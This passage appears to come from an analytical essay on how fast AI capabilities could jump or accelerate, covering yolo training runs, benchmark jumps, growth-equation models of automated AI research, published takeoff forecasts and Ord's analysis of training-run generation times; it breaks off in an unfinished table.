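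He cites the human brain as evidence that one exists. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, which suggests to him that it relies mostly on a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. People went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change in that design. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has yet found.

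Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, on roughly one gaming graphics card. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since then, it has increased about 600 times. The largest clusters would then have several hundred thousand times as much compute as the new algorithm needed, and whoever discovered it could scale it up at once. A gain of that size equals about twelve years of software progress at threefold a year. The yolo-run fear depends on a jump like this, and Byrnes thinks it could happen without the AI improving itself.

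The number is open to doubt. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each needs one byte of storage, the brain needs 100 terabytes, some 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. A less extreme estimate is that a brain performs around 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime of learning, about a twentieth of what Microsoft AI used for pretraining. Matching that would still be a large improvement on current methods, but both figures depend on crude comparisons between neurons and arithmetic.

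The usual reply, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be very profitable, but he lists a few possible exceptions, including nuclear chain reactions, Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points out that elegant mathematical proofs can take a very long time to find.

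A better reply is that the first version of a new algorithm would probably be bad. Researchers would find a partial version, combine it with existing language models, and improve it over months or years, as they did with earlier advances. Several alternatives to the standard network perform about as well as it does but don't clearly beat it, so new designs don't automatically bring large gains. But those alternatives all belong to the same broad family, and Byrnes is talking about something outside it.

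If he is right, the gamble to worry about is taking an algorithm straight from toy experiments to a full cluster. Training runs of intermediate size would give some warning, because an algorithm that powerful should already perform extraordinarily well on a few chips. A company that skipped those runs would lose the warning and might gain only a few weeks.

### Emergent abilities

Other people expected jumps from ordinary language models. In the 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei (who later described yolo runs) and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply, which nobody looking only at the smaller models would have predicted.

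Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits needed changing, the sudden improvement became gradual.

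Suppose a task has 20 steps, an error in any step ruins the result, and each generation of models makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Generation | Errors per step | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

The models improve at a constant rate, but if you check only whether they finish the task, the first generation seems almost incapable and the fourth seems fairly competent.

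Later work restored part of the original claim. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, after which performance improved. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues predicted some of these improvements by training small models further on the task, which made the ability appear earlier. The method worked for models trained with up to about four times as much compute as the small ones.

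Pretraining loss usually improves smoothly, but some abilities depend on it in ways that are hard to forecast. Scoring whole tasks as pass or fail may also be the right measure for practical purposes. A company that wants an experiment finished gets little from a model that does 18 of the 20 steps correctly, unless a person is there to fix the other two. An ordinary improvement could therefore take a system from needing constant help to needing very little, and the company would see a jump even if the model's error rate had fallen exactly as forecast.

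### Jumps in the history of technology

In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a search for sudden advances in nearly forty technological trends. It found ten events that each clearly produced a jump, on at least one measure, of more than a century's progress at the previous rate. Another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which relied on a physical threshold much like the one in Yudkowsky's example. They also include the *Great Eastern* of 1858, which is a closer match for a yolo run. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to be far larger than any earlier ship. It worked but lost money carrying passengers, and later laid telegraph cables across the Atlantic.

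A jump on one measure often mattered little. Ship size jumped, but travel and trade did not advance by a century. The group also chose many of its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the count shows that jumps are possible but not how often to expect one. AlexNet, the neural network behind the best-known surprise in modern AI, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin, but its improvement fell short of ten years of progress at the contest's previous rate. That rate was based on only two years of earlier results.

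Yudkowsky distrusts arguments from historical comparisons because people choose different comparisons and get different answers. Ray Kurzweil compares the future of AI with the history of computer chips, Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming, and one sceptic compared it with prophecies of a new world, which have all failed. Still, past technological jumps are some guide to how surprised we should be by another one.

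### The largest steps on Epoch's index

The most useful long record of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

In Epoch's table of models released up to August 2026, the two largest increases in the record score came one after the other. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The smaller o1-mini set a new record of 136.6, 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while o1-preview scored 5.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December, the full o1 raised the record by another 6.0 points. No later model in the table raised it by more than 3.2.

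Altogether, the record rose 12.7 points in six months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, after which the index grew by about 15 points a year. A rise of 12.7 points would take about ten months at that rate, and about nineteen at the slower rate before April 2024. OpenAI's new way of using reinforcement learning put the record between four months and a little over a year ahead of the trend, depending on which rate is used.

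Four months may even be an overestimate. o1 arrived only about 1.6 months ahead of a straight line fitted to the leading models since April 2024. But the fit includes o1 itself, so the 1.6-month figure understates the jump.

OpenAI didn't keep the lead for long either. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, five weeks after o1, and scored within 3 points of it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March. This favours Hanson's view over Yudkowsky's, at least for a jump of this size, because rivals could see that the approach worked and reproduce it within months. According to Globaia, the overall record has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since GPT-4.

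The index may also have a new largest step. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By November, Globaia put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. This 8-point rise in the top score in about two months would be larger than o1-mini's and equal to about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for reasoning models.

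However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch recalculates every score as it adds models and tests. GPT-4 fell from 126 in the August table to 122 in the November figures, and the same recalculation may have changed Astra's score. GPT-5 is a safer starting point because its score is always 150. The highest score rose 24 points in the fifteen months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. That is faster than before, but far less than a decade's progress in one release.

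OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and no independent index score is available for it yet. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own comparison, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

### Six weeks on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on individual tests can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent on 24 July 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published less than six weeks later, on 3 September, reports a score of 62.7 per cent, more than double that of Opus 5.

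On Epoch's index, the same two models are only about 4 points apart, or roughly four months of progress. The difference on ARC-AGI-3 is real, but it applies to one kind of ability. The models also come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show how much one training run improved on its predecessor.

The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The same Astra model scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, built around OpenAI's own features for managing context. An October 2026 EconoTimes article notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

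Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, more than the 33-point difference between Opus 5 and Astra. Both of Astra's scores come from the same model, so the difference between them didn't come from a training run. A large jump in what a system can do might therefore come from better software around an existing model, with no big training run for anyone to supervise.

Astra's strengths are also uneven. Lee gives it a record 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. To set off a feedback loop, a run would have to improve the skills used in AI research, such as writing code and choosing experiments. A jump in mathematics or puzzle games may bring only part of that improvement.

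### A step or a steeper slope?

When the public record shows a sudden jump in capability, outsiders can't tell whether progress inside the company was also sudden, because laboratories never release some of the models they train and may hold others back for months. Anthropic's models in 2026 are the best example, because an independent evaluator saw some of the data missing from the public record.

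METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on benchmark results for the company's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training runs finished between July and October. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

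In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the three unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in Anthropic's scores, because they continue along the steeper line. From the public models alone, thezvi explains, one could argue that the scores stepped up once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. An unusually big run might have caused such a step, since Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors.

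Other readers think the question is still open. Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme, who argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. They estimate that if one bigger run caused the jump, the real acceleration is 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the overall acceleration, which counts against the bigger-run explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

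The disagreement is hard to settle because one exceptional run and a lasting speedup in research can produce the same score. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year. If it has one exceptional run worth 14 extra points, it gains 29 that year and then goes back to 15. If its research has become about twice as fast, it gains 29 that year and 29 again the next. Only later models can show which has happened, and each takes months to train. After an extraordinary yolo run, a company could measure within days how good the new model was, but it would have to build at least one successor to learn whether the jump was speeding up further progress.

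## When would automated AI research speed itself up?

Suppose a company has a system that can do all of its AI research. Each software improvement gives the company more or better automated researchers, who find further improvements. But each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have a standard equation for comparing them. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in the supplement to their paper.

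### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of a company's software. If a new design needs half the compute for the same performance, A doubles. Let E be research labour, meaning the effective number of researchers, whether they are people or AI systems. The equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software quality is rising at a given moment. (A and β mean something different here than in the Chinchilla formula.)

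The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team can improve its software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

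As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If better software makes a model cheaper to run, the company can run proportionally more copies on the same chips. If better software makes training more efficient, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then also rises in proportion, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable." In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage improvement per unit of time:

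(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

When software quality doubles, the automated workforce doubles too. But ideas are then harder to find, so the company needs 2^(1/r) times as many researchers to keep improving software at the same percentage rate. If r is 1.39, it needs only 1.65 times as many, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.95, it needs 2.07 times as many, so progress slows slightly.

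### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

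The pace has risen tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. To keep the sum simple, they add up nine:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

At the original pace, 8.5 doublings would take 38 months, so the company would have made just over three years of ordinary progress in 17 months and would not yet be ten years ahead. Most of the growth would come immediately afterwards, because the doublings keep getting shorter and their total never exceeds 19 months, at which point the equation makes software quality infinite. Chan and colleagues say that this is impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips can only run so fast. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches its physical limits.

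If we lower λ to 0.96 and change nothing else, r becomes 0.95 and the result reverses, so each doubling takes about 4 per cent longer than the last.

| Case (β = 1.01, first doubling 4.5 months) | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Final pace compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated, λ = 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
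| Automated, λ = 1.06 | 1.05 | 97% | 35 months | 1.4 times |
| Automated, λ = 0.96 | 0.95 | 104% | 47 months | 0.73 times |
| Fixed number of human researchers | no loop | 201% | about 200 years | 0.002 times |

The second and third rows are on opposite sides of the threshold, but the time they take for nine doublings differs by only a year. Unlike in Fermi's reactor, nothing abrupt happens when r passes 1. A company with r at 0.95 and one with r at 1.05 would look similar for a couple of years.

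The last row shows how much the loop matters even when it fades. With r at 0.95, an automated workforce in this model does in four years what would take a fixed human team two centuries. Real companies have avoided that slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

The 17-month figure is much less certain than the condition that r must exceed 1. The speed depends on λ − β, so two cases with the same r can take very different times. The value of 1.40 for λ is also odd, because it means that a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 630 times as fast, so each researcher would become more productive as others joined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that, for technological research in general, a hundredfold increase in effort over a year would speed up progress only about thirtyfold. If duplicated work explained that whole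 shortfall, λ would be about 0.74. With r still at 1.39, the tenfold pace would then arrive after about 30 months.

The length of the first doubling is also uncertain. If software efficiency triples each year, a doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 4.5, and the 30 months become 51. So with the same r, research could reach ten times its current pace in a year and a half or in more than four years.

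### Is r above 1?

Chan and colleagues took their values of λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors. Roughly speaking, if software efficiency quadruples when research effort doubles, r is 2.

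The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so even its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it. Taken at face value, these figures favour acceleration, but in those two fields the data also fit a loop that fades.

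There are several reasons to doubt these estimates. Counting papers leaves out people at AI companies who train models but publish little. It also misses ideas that cross between fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let a signal skip past a layer, an idea that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. They say that the data can't determine λ and β separately, and that an exponent above 1 on research inputs is unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than the estimate of either one.

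To avoid counting papers, they tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI since late 2022. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold), staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold), and software efficiency at 1.1 (threefold). They guessed from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If staff account for the other third, total research input grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency, 1.1, by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

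That is almost the same as the fading case in the table. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, which OpenAI also benefits from. Universities have probably expanded their research more slowly than OpenAI has, so including them would lower the growth in input and raise r. Still, a reasonable change of method moves the central estimate from well above the threshold to just below it.

The most serious problem is that computing power and software improved together. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent gains from research may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, greatly improves efficiency when developers train with a lot of compute, but helps much less at small scale. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that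 add most to capability at scale also take the most compute to find and check.

The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so it cannot produce a purely software-driven explosion. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for a fixed stock of chips divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1.

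The estimates of r also use the efficiency of training a model, but the workforce grows in exact proportion to A only if A means the efficiency of running one. More efficient training gives a company a smarter system, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. It could be worth a great many, if even an enormous number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill suggest that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would change very little.

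*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this distinction into the growth model by keeping some tasks that only humans can do. In the long run, research capacity in the model grows either at the rate effective compute grows or at the rate the limit from human-only tasks eases as their share shrinks, whichever is slower. A company that makes its AI ten times cheaper to run therefore gains little if the rest of its research still has to wait for a step that only people can do.

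Other omissions make a speedup look less likely. Most estimates of r count only improvements in pretraining, not in post-training or scaffolding. Automated researchers might also choose work that needs fewer experiments, or learn to predict large runs from smaller ones than today's. Nobody has measured how much these would add.

Even a perfect estimate of r might not help much, because economists built this type of model for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and an automated workforce might grow by that much in a day. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that an infinite number of them would finish instantly. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments. Finally, the equation makes progress perfectly smooth, but the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that it would come in separate rounds.

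These estimates suggest that r is somewhere near 1, but values of 0.4 and 3 are both still possible. That range is too wide to conclude either that an explosion will follow full automation or that diminishing returns will prevent one.

### How many automated researchers?

Takeoff could be much faster than the 17-month calculation suggests, because the calculation starts at the pace of today's human researchers. This treats the automated workforce as no more productive at first than the people it replaced, but Chan and colleagues estimate that the workforce would be far larger.

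One estimate of the size of an automated research workforce starts from OpenAI's chips for running models, which can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a day of research, the chips could run 20 million automated researchers. Allowing for an error of about ten times in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ.

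The estimate depends on expert-level AI costing about as much to run as today's models. If the first system that can replace a researcher is ten times as expensive per token, the workforce will be a tenth the size. The estimate also depends on the company using all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for paying customers. And a model that writes half a million tokens may not have done a good day's work, because it could have used most of them on a mistake that a person would have spotted in the first hour.

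Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar calculation in the essay series Situational Awareness and expected about 100 million human-equivalents by 2027. He assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is close to the lowest value Chan and colleagues consider, which helps explain why his estimate is near the top of their range.

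A workforce this large could matter even if r is below 1. Aschenbrenner distinguishes a "growth effect", in which progress keeps accelerating, from a "level effect", a large one-time boost that gradually wears off. He compares the level effect to a country raising its spending on science from 1 to 20 per cent of national income. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, but only after decades of unusually fast progress.

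The same equation gives the size of the boost. If research labour suddenly rises M-fold and r is below 1, progress speeds up at once and then slows. By the time it returns to its old pace, software quality has improved by a factor of M^(r/(1−r)).

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is only 0.5. If automation then makes the workforce a thousand times larger, progress at first runs about 32 times as fast as before. After 13 months, it has slowed to its old pace, but software has improved a thousandfold, which would have taken almost four years at the old pace. By the usual definition, the loop has fizzled out, but people living through those 13 months might have trouble telling it apart from an explosion.

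That example ignores the need for chips to run experiments, so it probably overstates how fast progress would be. But it shows that even with r below 1, a large enough workforce could produce years of progress in one year while the feedback loop was already weakening.

### How fast the forecasters expect it to go

Aschenbrenner's forecast relies mainly on this first boost. He puts ordinary algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. If automated researchers work ten times as fast, they reach his 100,000-fold gain within a year without any further speedup.

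He thinks a tenfold speedup is a cautious estimate, because he expects about a million times more research effort. In the equation, that corresponds to a λ of only about 0.17, so his estimate already allows for a lot of waste and waiting.

He also expects the loop to sustain itself. He says that software became about 100 times as efficient in four years, while research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. That would make r about 2. But in this rough calculation he attributes the whole gain to the larger staff, when the laboratories were also buying far more chips in those years.

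Forethought argued in March 2025 that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much progress would follow in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also for Forethought. They varied the initial speedup, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years. Aschenbrenner's main expectation is therefore fairly unlikely by their estimate.

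Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, started from milestones instead. They wrote it for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Their starting point is a "superhuman coder", which can do the coding of a laboratory's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. They then guessed how long people working alone, on a fixed stock of chips, would need to reach each later stage:

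- about 4 years to reach an AI as good as the best human researcher (with a 15 per cent chance that the coder already is one)
- another 19 years to reach one vastly better than any human researcher
- another 95 years to reach one much better than the best human at every cognitive task

These add up to 118 years. But they guessed that AI would speed up software research 5-fold at the first stage, then 25-fold, 250-fold and finally 2,000-fold. With these speedups, the median time from the first stage to the last is about one year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80 per cent interval for the last stage runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

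The group has since slowed its forecast. In its December model (AI Futures, 2025), takeoff depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20 per cent longer than the last, so the feedback would weaken without more chips. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

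Overall, Lifland expects progress to be a little faster than in the model's results. He gives a 30 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60 per cent within three.

| Forecast | From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | Fully automated research at today's pace | Ten times today's pace | 17 months |
| Situational Awareness | Fully automated research | Software 100,000 times as efficient | A year or less |
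| Davidson and Houlden | Fully automated research | More than 3 years of progress; more than 10 years | 60% chance within a year; 20% chance within a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About a year (median) |
| Lifland, in AI Futures | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | 30% chance within a year, 60% within three |

These forecasts differ more than they appear to in the last column. In Chan and colleagues' case, software improves only about 13-fold in the first twelve months, compared with Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold. It passes 100,000-fold in the nineteenth month, but only days before the equation goes to infinity, when its results are not reliable.

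The five forecasts are not independent evidence, because most rely on the same few trends in algorithmic progress and the last two come from the same group. That group slowed its takeoff forecast mainly because it adopted a new way of estimating whether the loop would sustain itself. Kokotajlo thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about particular numbers. If he is right, even a precise-looking median mostly reflects the forecaster's choice of model.

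### What one lucky run would change

Suppose a company that has already automated its research does a yolo run that produces a model ten times as efficient as its last one. In the growth equation, A rises tenfold at once, but λ and β stay the same, so r does too.

If r is 1.39, as in the worked case, the company skips the first 3.3 doublings and saves about 11 of the 17 months. From then on, its software improves about 2.5 times as fast as before the run. If r is 0.95, the same run puts the company about 16 months ahead, but its software then improves about 11 per cent more slowly than before, because the run has used up some of the easier ideas.

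So a successful run puts AI progress further ahead, but whether progress accelerates from there depends on r. If r is above 1, the explosion happens even without the run, some months later. If r is below 1, even a very lucky run can't make the loop sustain itself. A lead of 11 months could still matter a great deal to rivals, or to a government that needed the time to prepare.

This changes if research isn't yet fully automated when the run begins. Suppose the previous model could do everything except one step that only people could do, and all its other work had to wait for them. A modest gain in ability might let the new model do that step too. The company could then replace a few thousand people with millions of copies and get the whole level effect at once. The results could be extraordinary, but a cautious run that produced the same gain would have them too. The people doing that last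 step would probably have noticed that no other step still needed people.

A yolo run could also discover something like the new learning algorithm that Byrnes expects. This might give researchers many new easy ideas to pursue and so lower β, which the equation treats as fixed. Nobody has data on how r would change after such a discovery, since the existing estimates all describe research on the current kind of neural network.

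*Situational Awareness* mentions Wei's yolo runs in its argument for an explosion, but as one of the ways an explosion would keep going after it had started. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to become extremely good at these runs. They would have read every paper and learned from every experiment at the company, so they could often get a new design right on the first try and free the chips that people would have used for testing.

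## How fast could the loop turn if every round needs a training run?

The automated researchers would be copies of a finished model, and most of them would get no better until the company finished the next one. The growth equation leaves out this delay, because it assumes that every improvement reaches the researchers as soon as they find it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how the delay would affect an explosion. He defines the generation time as the time one full round of the loop takes, from one system to the improved one that replaces it.

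If a round includes pretraining, even a very successful yolo run completes only one round. The next round isn't complete until the new model has helped design a successor and the company has trained it.

### Ord's theorem

Suppose a company completes four rounds a year, each lasting three months, and the rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 64 and then 1,024. If the pattern continued, the next four rounds would multiply it by about 67 million. But capability would still be finite on any date, because the company would have finished a limited number of rounds and each would have multiplied capability by a finite amount.

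In the continuous model, software quality reaches infinity on a definite date whenever r is above 1. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. Ord proves that separate rounds produce such a curve only under a stricter condition. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the amount of capability it adds. Capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if:

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

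In words, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their gains have to add up without limit.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains from the rounds add up to a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are. If the lengths have a finite total but the gains do not, all the rounds finish by some fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

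Rounds of three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, each half as long as the last, meet the time condition because infinitely many of them fit into six months. Rounds with a minimum length never meet it. Rounds that shrink towards zero can also fail if they shrink too slowly. For example, lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on add up to infinity.

Doubling times can hide the fact that rounds aren't getting shorter. In the example with four rounds a year, capability doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from three months to about three weeks, and would keep falling towards zero in later rounds, even though every round still takes three months.

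The theorem describes the eventual shape of the curve, which can be a poor guide to how fast capability grows. Ord compares two extreme loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has an asymptote. But if both start at A = 1, then after four rounds, or about two units of time, A has reached a number with 620 digits in the first loop and about 3.1 in the second.

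Knowing that a process has no asymptote isn't much comfort. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, it would deliver a decade of progress every year, which Ord thinks could be dangerous.

His result also makes an explosion harder to recognise from early data. A measure of capability could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and continue that pattern forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. Some measures can also go to infinity without much else changing. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of computer task, but a system could have that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

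### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten rounds indefinitely. A feedback loop in AI development can take decades (a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips), months (better pretraining) or seconds (a better scaffold around an existing model). The loops that take seconds change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. The slower loops could probably speed up by a large factor, but each would eventually reach a minimum length.

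With such a floor, he thinks an explosion could go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, if each round still improves the system by the same percentage. Finally, the improvements run out and progress levels off.

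The shorter a round can be, the more alarming the machine-speed phase would be. If each round improves software by 20 per cent, three-month rounds would roughly double its quality every year, while one-week rounds would multiply it about 13,000-fold every year. Ord argues that rounds have a minimum length but doesn't estimate it, and he suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

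### How long runs take

If each round of the loop includes pretraining, the length of current training runs gives a rough minimum for how long a round takes. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Chan and colleagues' figure of three months or more comes from an analysis Epoch AI published in July 2025, so it is older than it looks.

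Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out, and found that their training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It had earlier found growth of 1.2-fold a year among notable AI models of all kinds since 2010.

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, for economic reasons. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start earlier to get more computing time, but the run then uses older chips and algorithms. If the available technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, the value of a run of L years is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips at a given price improve 1.35-fold. The combined improvement is about fourfold, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months. This matches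 Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) put the limit at 14 to 15 months, but Epoch AI has since updated its figures for the underlying trends.

By the same formula, if automated researchers improved algorithms ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, g would be about 11 and the best run would last about a month. Anything longer would be out of date before it finished. A company in an intelligence explosion would therefore want shorter runs for ordinary commercial reasons, which would also speed up the loop.

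Overlapping training runs lets a company produce models more often, but doesn't by itself shorten the loop. If a company starts a three-month run every month, it will get a new model every month, but the AI that helps design each run has to exist before the run begins. So an improvement still takes at least three months to lead to better research.

### The 17-month case in rounds

The worked case with r at 1.39 reached ten times the initial pace of research in 17 months, assuming that software improvements fed back into research continuously. We can see how much that assumption matters by letting the automated workforce improve only at the end of each round and keeping everything else the same.

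| Length of a round | Software gain after 12 months | Time to a tenfold pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | 13-fold | 17 months |
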